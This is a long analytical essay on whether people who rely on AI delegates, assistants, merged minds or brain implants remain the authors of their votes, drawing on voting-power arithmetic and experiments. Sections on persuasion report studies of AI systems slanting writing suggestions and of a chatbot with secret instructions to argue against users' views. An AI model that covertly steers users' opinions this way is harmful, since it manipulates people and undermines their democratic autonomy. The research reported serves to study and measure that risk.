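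Schwitzgebel expects some AI systems that could reasonably be regarded either as persons or as falling far short of personhood. If such systems could vote but were not persons, people could lose their hospitals because they were outvoted by things with no real interests, while denying the vote to systems that were persons would wrong them on an enormous scale. A state could start with other protections, as it does for children, who have rights but cannot vote. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* suggests there is a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving them more legitimate power. Property rights are an example, because a digital population that owned most of the economy would have considerable influence over elections even if it could not vote.

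### One joint mind, one vote or several

Merging raises the opposite problem, because it could reduce the number of voters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) discusses science fiction in which two lovers fuse into one being. Under a strict rule of one vote per person, that being would have one vote, where the couple had two.

In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen distinguish two ways in which a group can become one. Its members may come to share beliefs, aims and reasoning, or to share experiences, so that one feels what another feels. Both are matters of degree, so a merger can be partial. In a broad hivemind, the members remain agents within a larger one, as directors do within a company. In a narrow hivemind, they dissolve into the whole and nobody could recover them as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen think even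 a narrow hivemind could be desirable if people consent to join, since it might offer closer intimacy, better problem-solving and less selfishness.

Danaher and Petersen's distinction suggests a rule for counting votes, though they do not discuss elections. If ten villagers link their minds and each can still disagree with the others, they should keep ten votes, as ten members of a political party do. If they have merged into one being with one opinion, the case for ten votes is weaker. Danaher and Petersen hold that people who keep enough individuality in a hivemind should be free to withdraw from it. An electoral office could use that freedom as a rough test, giving a vote to each member who could still leave and vote differently.

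Giving a hivemind only one vote would encourage its members to claim they were still separate people. Ten villagers who had become one being could keep ten votes this way, and the electoral office would have little way to check. Their votes would not be secret either. The secret ballot protects a wife from her husband and a worker from her employer because neither can see how she voted. In a group that shares experiences, everyone would know immediately who had voted against the rest.

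Cutting the group to one vote is hard to defend too. A hivemind with a thousand bodies has a thousand bodies that might need medical care, so it has far more at stake in a hospital closure than a single person does. Perhaps the fairest compromise would let a joint mind keep one vote for each human who entered it, but give it none for the AI systems it absorbed. The legislator and her AI system would then share one vote at a general election, the same number she had before. If the AI system had already been a person with its own vote, the law would have to decide whether they kept both votes.

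*Human Enhancements and Voting* (Blodgett-Ford, 2021) notes that a consciousness spread over several human bodies and some machinery would challenge the American rule that voters must be human. "Human" can mean a member of a species or someone with moral rights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* explains, and a networked mind might be human in one sense but not the other. Blodgett-Ford proposes rewriting the article on elections in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to cover all living or conscious "beings" instead of people. That would stop a court from striking people off the roll because of their implants, but it would leave open how many beings there were in the network.

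### Whether a delegate's vote is one's own

A British voter who is abroad can appoint a proxy, and the vote still counts as the voter's own because the proxy is supposed to follow instructions. An AI delegate might also just follow instructions. But it might have to interpret a vague one, such as "vote for whoever will protect the hospital", or predict what its owner would want on a question she has never considered. The vote becomes less clearly hers as the delegate makes more of the decision.

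*One Person, One Bot* (2025) discusses schemes in which every citizen has a personal AI delegate. Each delegate would answer to one owner, who could adjust it to her habits and preferences, unlike a single AI politician that takes input from everybody. Citizens would still have equal numbers of votes, but those votes would be less independent if a few companies supplied all the delegates.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard from Jarrett and colleagues, under which a faithful delegate should lead the group to the same outcome as if the person had taken part herself. This is a sensible target for a small group looking for a compromise. In a large election it is far too easy to meet, because a single vote almost always leaves the result unchanged, and even a delegate that voted for the wrong party would usually pass. A stricter test would require the delegate to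 vote exactly as she would have, but that is not enough either. If a neighbour stole her ballot paper and marked it as she would have, she would still not have cast her vote. She must also have authorised the delegate and have a real chance to stop or correct it.

Low and colleagues tested how people use the chance to correct an AI agent that speaks for them. On their public platform, an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views and periodically joins debates for which it judges that memory sufficient. It submits an opinion and ranks possible joint statements while the user is away. Users can edit everything, and a weekly email shows them one recent action to review. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one.

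The other 83 may have been content with what their agents contributed, or they may not have checked. If they hadn't checked, the right to correct their agents did little to make the opinions their own. Corrections also changed only what an agent did later, not its past contributions to similar debates. This would matter more in an election, because nobody can take back a secret ballot after the count. An AI delegate could at least show its owner the ballot and get her approval before casting it. That would take her a minute and remove most of the doubt about whose vote it was, unless she always approved without reading.

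*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale (2026)* favors AI that helps citizens express their views and understand one another over AI that speaks for them. It notes that delegation concentrates influence even when the delegates are people. Under "liquid democracy", a voter can give her vote to someone she trusts, who can pass it on, so a few popular delegates may collect many votes. This objection to delegation is weaker for people who would otherwise not vote. A badly informed delegate may represent someone with three jobs better than no vote would, but it also lets politicians stop asking why she has no time to vote.

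The legislator has less freedom to delegate than her voters do, because they chose her to use her judgement for them. When the US House of Representatives let absent members vote by proxy from 2020 to 2022, it required each member to give the proxy exact instructions. A parliament could apply the same rule to AI delegates. The legislator's system could then cast her "no" on the hospital bill while she was ill, but it could not decide how to vote on an amendment that arrived that afternoon.

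### If only some people can merge

This section has so far assumed that anyone could merge with AI. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would be allowed to merge and who would own the computers that run digital minds. Torres expects the billionaires who control the technology to keep it for themselves, because they already live behind gates and build bunkers, and sees uploading as another way for them to escape everyone else.

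Commercial motives, however, favour wide access, because companies usually earn more by selling a product to billions of people than by hoarding it. Mobile phones were once a luxury for bankers, and many poor farmers now own one. Merge Labs also says it wants to reach as many people as possible. But Torres' question about ownership would remain even if access became cheap. A merged farmer whose memory ran on a company's servers would depend on the company in a way that its owners did not. The order in which people merged could also matter, because those who merged first might write the rules for the rest.

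Merged people might then claim that they deserved more political power. John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, proposed in 1861 that educated people should have extra votes, and some British graduates did vote twice, once at home and once for a university seat, until Parliament ended the practice in 1948. The philosopher Daniel Wikler made a more troubling argument in a 2009 essay on cognitive enhancement. It can be put like this:

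1. Societies restrict the liberties of adults who cannot manage important decisions safely.
2. How much ability a person needs depends on how complicated the society is.
3. If most people became much more intelligent, they might build a society too complicated for everyone else.
4. They could then restrict the liberties of unenhanced people for the same reason that societies now restrict those of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

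This argument does not assume that anyone despises unenhanced people. A merged majority might sincerely believe that the legislator's unmerged constituents needed protection from a nine-thousand-page hospital bill.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan replied the same year that moral status has a threshold, and that everyone above it has the same basic standing, however much they differ in intelligence. The National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) gives an example of crossing such a threshold. If scientists gave chimpanzees the practical reason and autonomy of adult humans, the chimpanzees would then be owed human rights. It is much harder to say what new kind of right a brilliant person would gain by becoming twice as brilliant. Shulman and Bostrom take seriously the possibility of beings with higher moral status than humans, but call it controversial.

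Buchanan's threshold argument rebuts the claim that merged people matter more, but it does not by itself rebut Wikler's. Someone can have full moral status and no vote, as a clever sixteen-year-old does in most countries. A better answer to Wikler is that people choose how complicated their institutions are. If merged officials write ballots that only merged voters can follow, the fault lies with the ballots. Blodgett-Ford describes how this might happen without any law against unenhanced voters. To save on printing, officials could replace the explanation of a ballot question with a code that voters read through their implants. American history gives reason to worry about such barriers. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet Southern states used literacy tests and poll taxes to keep most Black citizens from voting for almost another century.

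Besides helping to choose policies, votes force governments to notice how those policies affect people. A farmer who lives an hour from the nearest surgeon knows things about those effects that an economist who has merged with AI may not. If the economist understands a bill on hospitals better, she can try to persuade him. Danaher (2013), in *On the Need for Epistemic Enhancement*, sees a deep harmony between the individual and the common good in enhancing what people can know. That is a reason to spread the technology, not to give its first buyers more votes. If merged people did get extra votes and merging required a subscription, the operator could create votes by signing up customers and abolish them by cancelling accounts.

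### How often a bloc decides

Power can be very unequal even when everyone has an equal right to vote. In 1964 the governing board of Nassau County, New York, had six members with 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and needed 58 of the 115 to pass anything. Any two of the three members with the most votes could reach 58, and no group without two of them could. The other three members' votes could therefore never change the result, even though one of them had 21. The lawyer John Banzhaf used this example in 1965 to argue that a vote is worth only as much as its chance of changing the result. The British scientist Lionel Penrose had developed the same idea in 1946.

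Their approach also shows what happens when many votes are cast as a bloc. Suppose N people each toss a coin to choose between two parties. The winning party will typically lead by about √N votes. A bloc of B further votes decides the election whenever that lead is smaller than B. For large N, the chance of this is the probability that a standard normal variable, which follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, lies between −B/√N and B/√N.

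With a million other voters, √N is 1,000. A single voter then decides about 0.08 per cent of elections, or one in 1,250. A bloc of 3,000 decides about 99.7 per cent, so an operator who controlled 3,000 AI delegates could choose the winner of nearly every election of this size.

That conclusion is overstated because it assumes that people vote at random. Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi argued in 2004 that this assumption makes large elections far closer than they really are. If a million people voted at random, one party would hardly ever win by more than 0.3 percentage points. Real voters respond to the same recessions, scandals and candidates, so their votes shift together and many elections are not close. Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption against American and European election results and rejected it.

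Suppose instead that the margin between the parties varies around a tie with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A bloc decides the election when it is larger than the margin among everyone else, with both measured as shares of all votes. The figures below illustrate the two models and are not estimates for any country.

| Size of bloc, with a million other voters | Share of all votes | How often it decides if others vote at random | How often it decides if the margin typically varies by 5 points |
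|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.08% | 0.0016% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 68% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 5% |
| About 110,000 | 10% | Practically always | 95% |

Gelman and colleagues' objection greatly reduces the power of a small bloc but not of a large one. Whoever controlled a tenth of the votes would still choose the winner in 19 out of 20 elections. Trade unions and churches have sometimes hoped to deliver that many votes, but their members could ignore them in the polling booth. An operator whose AI delegates cast the votes directly would not depend on people voting as they were told.

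Votes can also move together without anyone controlling them, since a million personal delegates could share a leaning that none of their owners chose. Low and colleagues scored how similar agents' opinions were within the same debate, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike, so buying delegates from several companies might not add much variety. However, only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording need not mean similar votes.

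*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience (2025)* examines AI representatives that stand in for people who abstain, and finds that their errors upset the results of majority voting more than the results of fairer voting methods. This makes sense because, when the winner takes everything, a small error near the halfway point can reverse the result.

### A small slant in many people's advice

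Most people who use AI systems will probably go on casting their own votes for some time, so an operator would have influence over those votes but no control. Suppose 40 per cent of voters in a two-party race are coupled to the same AI system, and a slant in its answers raises each one's chance of backing a particular party by 5 percentage points. That party's share of the total vote rises by 2 points (40 per cent of 5) and the other party's falls by 2, so the margin moves by 4.

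If the margin again varies around a tie with a standard deviation of 5 points, the slant reverses every election that the favoured party would have lost by less than 4 points, which is about 29 per cent of all elections. The party would win about 79 per cent of elections instead of half, even though 19 out of 20 coupled voters would vote as they would have anyway. Hardly any of them would feel that a machine had told them what to do.

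This example is also illustrative, and its result depends on its assumptions. If a rival system used by 20 per cent of voters had an equal slant the other way, the margin would move by only 2 points and about 16 per cent of elections would have a different winner. In a safe district, where one party usually wins by 20 points, the slant would change the result of fewer than one election in a thousand. The 5-point effect is also an assumption, and only experiments on persuasion can test it. But the example shows why competition between AI systems matters as much as the accuracy of any one of them, since opposite slants partly cancel out.

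A parliament has fewer voters than an electorate, so fewer people need to change their minds. If a hospital bill were going to pass by eight votes, five supporters switching sides would defeat it. An AI assistant shared by sixty members would not have to be very persuasive to switch five votes.

### Changing one side at a time

To find out who holds power in such cases, one can again ask what would change the legislator's vote, without settling whether she and her AI system are one person. The first question is whether her vote on the hospital bill would change if the system stayed the same but she wanted something different, for example if she cared more about short ambulance journeys than about better surgery. The second is whether it would change if she stayed the same but the system had different instructions, training or sources.

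| What changes her vote | Who determines it |
|---|---|
| Only a change in her preferences | She does |
| Only a change in the system | The system does, and its operator too if the operator can make that change at will |
| Either change | Both have influence |
| Neither change | Perhaps someone else, such as her party leader |

A single bill may mislead, so it is better to compare how much a legislator and her AI system influence her votes across many bills. If a change in what she wanted would alter 4 of her next 100 votes, and a change of system would alter 31, she has kept her seat but lost most of her influence over how she votes. It also helps to test changing what she wants and the system together. Suppose she votes against a bill whenever either she or the system objects to it. If both object, removing only one objection would not change her vote, so separate tests would wrongly suggest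 that neither has any influence.

The test works however closely a person is coupled to an AI. If the legislator uses a chatbot, a researcher could give her briefings from two different systems on comparable bills and compare her votes. If she has an AI delegate, she could tell it that she had changed her mind and see whether it voted differently. If it kept voting from an old record of her views, she would no longer control its votes, even if the record had once been accurate. For a joint mind, a researcher could compare its votes before and after an update to its AI part.

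The test fails when the AI system has shaped the person's preferences. Suppose the legislator had used her assistant for two years before the hospital bill arrived. Its summaries always began with costs, and she gradually came to care more about public savings than about ambulance journeys. Her vote would now change if her preferences did, but she would still vote to close the hospitals if a neutral assistant replaced hers. The test would therefore count her as fully in charge, even though two years of slanted summaries produced the preferences behind her vote.

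The test could start earlier, by asking what she would want now if she had always used a different assistant. If she would have opposed the bill, the assistant influenced her vote. But her parents, her teachers and the newspaper she reads influenced it too. Everyone's preferences have outside causes, so finding one does not show that a vote belongs to somebody else. The assistant differs from her parents mainly in scale and control, because its operator could deliberately nudge the preferences of millions of people in the same direction and change that direction later.

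It is also hard to establish how a system has affected someone's preferences. Low and colleagues point out that when a user's views change, the cause may be the platform, something the user read elsewhere or the passage of time. Nobody can observe what the legislator would have come to believe over the same two years with a different assistant. Researchers can give different systems to large groups of similar people and compare what they come to want, but that measures an average effect, and she still would not know which of her convictions came from the assistant.

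## Experiments on whether people remain the authors of choices made with machines

A legislator who votes with the help of an AI system will probably believe that the decision was hers. Experimenters can test how reliable such beliefs are by secretly changing what a machine does, then checking whether people notice and whether they choose differently. Their participants moved cursors, wrote short essays and chatted about policy, all with much less at stake than in a vote to close hospitals. But the legislator could make the same mistakes they did, either thinking she controls a system that isn't responding to her or adopting its view and believing it was her own.

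### False feedback from a brain-computer interface

A person's sense of agency is the feeling of having caused an action. This feeling is usually accurate. Someone who reaches for a cup and sees her hand move has in fact moved it. With a brain-computer interface, a computer turns the attempt into movement, so a researcher can make the computer do something else and then ask the person who was in control.

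Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, worked with a tetraplegic man who had used a brain implant for two years. Its 96 electrodes recorded from the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. When he tried to open or close his right hand, or to bend or straighten his thumb, a computer decoded the attempt and stimulated his forearm muscles to move the hand. He could not see his real hand, but a screen above his arm showed a virtual one. The researchers sometimes reversed the movement of the real hand, the virtual hand or both, so that a hand opened when he had tried to close it. After each of 844 trials, he said whether he had been in control. In the version that combined both kinds of feedback, he answered as follows.

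| Virtual hand on the screen | His own hidden hand | How often he said he was in control |
|---|---|---|
| Moved as he intended | Moved as he intended | 100% |
| Did the opposite | Moved as he intended | 69% |
| Moved as he intended | Did the opposite | 52% |
| Did the opposite | Did the opposite | 8% |

When both hands did the opposite of what he intended, he nearly always noticed. This supports the view that a person coupled to a machine still decides, at least to the extent that he can tell when it plainly disobeys a simple command. But when only the picture matched his intention, he claimed control in about half the trials, although his own hand was doing the opposite. The legislator would be in a similar position if her AI agent filed the wrong amendment and reported that it had filed the right one.

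He was the only participant, and his false feedback always contradicted him. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, had earlier tested what happens when a cursor moves independently of people's brain signals but sometimes goes where they want. Fifteen healthy people wore electrode caps and moved a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. When the cursor moved at random, they still felt that they were controlling it in about 39 per cent of trials, although individuals varied widely. When it followed their brain signals without delay, the figure was 84 per cent.

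People's sense of control depended on whether the cursor went the right way. In the random trials, they were as likely as not to feel in control once it had moved in the intended direction about 65 per cent of the time. How well the computer had decoded their brain activity explained only 0.07 per cent of the variation left after accounting for the cursor's movement. People mistook getting what they wanted for causing it. By the same reasoning, a legislator whose AI system voted as she wished 95 times out of 100 would probably feel in control of it, whether or not it would obey her in the other five.

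A false feeling of control can also reduce a person's actual control. *Mine Works Better* reviews an experiment by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which people received feedback that overstated their performance. It helped those who had been bad at controlling an interface, but those who had been good at it got worse.

Later work makes a single report of control look even less reliable. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, reanalysed the implanted man's data, using only trials in which one hand obeyed him and the other did not. Knowing which hand had obeyed helped them very little in predicting his answers. They could better predict whether he would say the movement was his from a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second, using the point it had reached in its cycle a quarter of a second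 before the movement. They think the rhythm may carry the brain's prediction of what the movement will be like, and they found a related pattern in healthy people. So his answer could change from one trial to the next even though the machine had overridden him in the same way.

### When the machine does more of the work

People may feel less in control as a machine takes over more of a task. Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, had 30 healthy people work in pairs to serve a meal with robots in a simulated kitchen. Participants gave commands through scalp electrodes, an eye tracker and a jaw-clench sensor. At the lowest level of automation, they steered the robot themselves. At the middle level, they sent it to a place and chose what it did there. At the highest level, they picked a dish and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

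Participants' ratings of how much control they felt differed only slightly between the levels (p = 0.046), and no two levels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop from the middle level to the highest came closest to significance. Full automation took much less work, and most participants preferred it. The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real loss of felt control, so it is weak evidence that there was none.

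Other experiments have found effects in opposite directions. In one by David Coyle and colleagues, a lot of help from a computer made people feel less in control, even when it helped them reach their goal. But *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* cites studies in which help made people feel more in control, even when they knew they were being helped, because it improved their performance on an unpredictable system. The gain may disappear when people already feel firmly in control without help. A legislator facing four hundred pages of hospital finance is unlikely to feel that way, so an assistant that guided her to a decision might well make her feel more in charge.

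Coyle has since studied people who give an instruction and leave the computer to act on it, which is closer to using an AI delegate. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, used the fact that people who cause an event tend to judge the gap between their action and its result as shorter than it was. In the second of their two experiments, the 47 people left after exclusions pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose points. They underestimated the gap between the key press and the voice by about 42 milliseconds on average, but not the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement. They seem to have had a gut feeling that they made the computer speak, but not that they moved the ghost.

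They were more discerning when asked directly whether they had caused the movement. When they had chosen the direction with an arrow key, they mostly said yes. When they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random, they mostly said no. Both answers were right. This is more encouraging for the coupled person than anything in the cursor experiments, since it suggests that people can judge their own part correctly if they stop to think about it. But this was an easy case, because they saw the whole sequence from key press to movement within about a second. The instruction "vote no on the hospital bill" is like pressing an arrow key, while "do what's best for the district" is closer to pressing the space bar, and the legislator might not see the result for weeks.

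### Writing with a slanted assistant

In all these experiments, the participants knew what they were trying to do, often because an arrow had shown them. An AI system that helps a legislator write a speech could also change what she is trying to do.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to favour one side, and others wrote without help. Five hundred independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

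Much of the same team then tried the method on more serious questions. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reported two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Science Advances published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, and Particle's *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* adds that this happened even when they did not accept the suggested text. A legislator might therefore adopt some of her assistant's opinions even if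 she rejected all of its suggestions.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen to people who are exercising their own judgement. Writers in the study accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they saw, so they never weighed the ones it left out. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and it used an openly opinionated assistant, so its explanation may not apply to more neutral tools. If the explanation is right, both sides of the argument about authorship are partly right, because the writers decided what to keep in each sentence but did not decide which options they were given.

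### AI systems against expert persuaders

A writing assistant influences people while they are busy with something else, but an AI system can also argue with them directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

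Ordinary people moved their partners' views by about 5 points relative to that group, professional canvassers by 7, elite debaters by 8 and AI systems by about 13. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had picked the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. After training against the AI system that beat them, they were still about 4 points behind. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

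The advantage seems to come from volume. AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human reply lengths and speeds, it did no better than the trained debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. In a fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21 pence.

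Being open to good arguments is part of deciding well, so if 37 true claims about ambulances convince the legislator, the vote is as much hers as if a colleague had convinced her. But false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If she cannot tell a true briefing from a false one, whoever controls the briefing has a good deal of control over her vote, however carefully she thinks about it.

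When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is some evidence that a person coupled with an AI system still makes their own choices, since people mostly drifted back to their earlier views. But a legislator who talks to an AI system on Monday and votes on Thursday would vote before the effect had time to fade.

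### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in persuasion experiments discuss a political topic because a researcher asked them to, and they seldom do so otherwise. In November, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that the large effects in such studies had not appeared in real life. A week later, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported an experiment that helps explain why.

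They built their own chatbot, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- One group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.
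- Another used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The last also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
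| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Covert argument had little effect partly because it was rare. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations, and four in ten people never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. Among those who did see the argument, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The covert messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

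This is the best evidence so far that ordinary users keep their own opinions while using a chatbot with a hidden agenda. Hints of this kind seem too weak to produce the 5-point slant in the earlier election example, though open argument seems easily strong enough. A 1-point effect would also be very hard to detect outside an experiment, so Tadepalli's failure to find one does not rule it out.

Velez and colleagues' participants were protected because they rarely talked about politics, but the legislator brings up the hospital bill herself, at length, because it is her job. A smaller experiment on the same platform comes closer to her situation. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a positive view and the others a balanced one. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That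 is about five times the covert effect, from a single assignment. The slanted writing assistants were also used on an assigned topic, and their effect was roughly half a point, about the same as that of the open conversation about basic income. The comparison is rough because the issues and scales differ, but it suggests that whether people work on the subject with the machine matters more than whether its slant is disclosed.

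### Whether people noticed the influence

Most participants in the autocomplete experiments did not realise that the suggestions were biased. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because warnings often help people resist misinformation.

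Velez and colleagues' covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them than the comparison group did, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. Such faint suspicion might drive away some of a company's customers, but it would hardly help them identify which of their opinions to re-examine.

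Noticing the persuasion probably doesn't help much anyway. People in the open conversation could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but support for the payment still moved by 21 points. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages moved views on policy by almost 10 points. Labelling the messages as AI-generated made no difference, even though most people believed the label. A law requiring the legislator's assistant to identify itself as AI would therefore do little to protect her judgement. Regular outside audits might do more. As Velez and colleagues point out, a chatbot can only persuade people through what it writes, so auditors who keep asking it the same questions could detect when its answers start to favour one side.

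### How well a model predicts its owner's choices

An AI delegate could misrepresent a person by guessing her opinions wrongly, even if it didn't influence them. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested such guesses with data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers had stated their preferences among policies from the two main candidates' programmes and given their age, sex, location and political orientation. The researchers trained six language models, including GPT-3.5 and several small open ones, on some of these preferences and had them predict the rest.

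They compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and people on the right always prefer the other candidate's. This is a sensible baseline, because a delegate that relied only on its owner's party would be no better than a party whip. The models beat it, so they captured some of the ways people depart from their own side. The first version of the paper put their accuracy at between 69 and 76 per cent. If that carried over to a parliament, a delegate would cast about 24 to 31 of every 100 votes differently from the legislator it represented.

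That version also reported that the models predicted liberal and college-educated participants significantly better than others. Uneven errors like these can reverse a result even when most predictions are right. Suppose 100 city voters support the hospital bill and 110 rural voters oppose it, and the delegates correctly predict 90 per cent of the city voters but only 70 per cent of the rural ones. The delegates would cast 123 votes for the bill and 87 against, so it would pass although most voters opposed it.

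*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), the latest paper in this line of work, repeats the comparison with the bundle rule and stresses that adding a model's predictions to a random sample of people gives a better estimate of what the whole population wants than the sample alone. This is useful for an opinion poll, where mistakes about individuals may cancel out, but less reassuring for someone whose own vote the model predicted wrongly.

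Language models seem to predict people's answers better when they have more information about each person. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave models the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then had the models answer survey questions as those people would. Because people's answers can change, the researchers asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later. The models matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own. Models given the interviews also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than models given only demographic facts.

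Even a perfect score on such a test would show only that a model can reproduce answers people have already given or would give without much thought, not that a delegate could adjust if the legislator changed her mind.

### Longer and closer coupling

A cursor trial lasts seconds, a persuasive conversation about a quarter of an hour, and even the covert chatbot experiment ran for only eight weeks. A legislator might use the same assistant for a whole term, and repeated conversations could sustain an effect that would fade after just one. The fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 over about ten months is equivalent to losing 17 per cent of the effect each month. If an assistant added one new point every month and old points faded at that rate, the total would level off at 1 ÷ 0.17, or nearly six points, and stay there for as long as the operator kept up the slant. Both assumptions are shaky, because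 persuasion usually fades fastest at first and the covert chatbot's effect did not accumulate from week to week. But no experiment has lasted long enough to rule out such a build-up.

None of the participants had merged with an AI system, either. The man with the implant was giving commands to his hand, not forming political opinions with a computer. The researchers also needed to know what people wanted before the machine interfered, whether from an arrow on the screen or from a survey taken weeks earlier. For a joint mind, the last independent record of what the legislator wanted would date from before the merger, and it would become less relevant every year. A researcher could still ask her whether she was the one deciding, but the AI system would help compose her answer.

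## Implant recipients, heavy users of AI, and who controls the connection

Nobody has lived in a joint mind, but some people have been coupled to a machine for years, a few of them through implants. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that Neuralink had counted more than 30 participants by November 2026. UCLH's *Seven GB-PRIME patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (2026) records that seven people had the surgery at one London hospital in the last three months of 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has now approved a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device, but the implant is still experimental. Far more people have cochlear implants, which also connect electronics to the nervous system, but those carry sound and play no part in what their users decide.

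### What implants do for their users

Before Noland Arbaugh received Neuralink's implant, he used a computer with a stick held in his mouth. He can now play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go. He told Vance that he had felt like a burden on his family ("I just draw in resources"), and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. In the weeks after his surgery, some of the implant's electrode threads slipped out of his brain, and he lost much of his control over the cursor. Neuralink restored it by changing the software that interprets his signals. Arbaugh chooses all his own chess moves, but he has depended on the company's engineers to be able to make them.

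Casey Harrell, the ALS patient at UC Davis, uses his implant to speak. When he tries to speak, electrodes record the activity in his motor cortex, and software converts it into speech sounds and then into the most likely sequence of words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, producing 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He has gone back to full-time work as an environmental advocate, according to Constantin.

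The often-quoted accuracy of 99 per cent comes from tests in which Harrell repeated sentences from a screen. In daily life, he rated 53 per cent of his sentences as exactly right straight away, corrected another 13 per cent himself and rated 26 per cent as mostly correct. About 8 per cent were wrong. He judged strictly, marking a sentence down for "cats" instead of "cat". But he also rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as mostly correct, and a listener could only guess which words he had meant.

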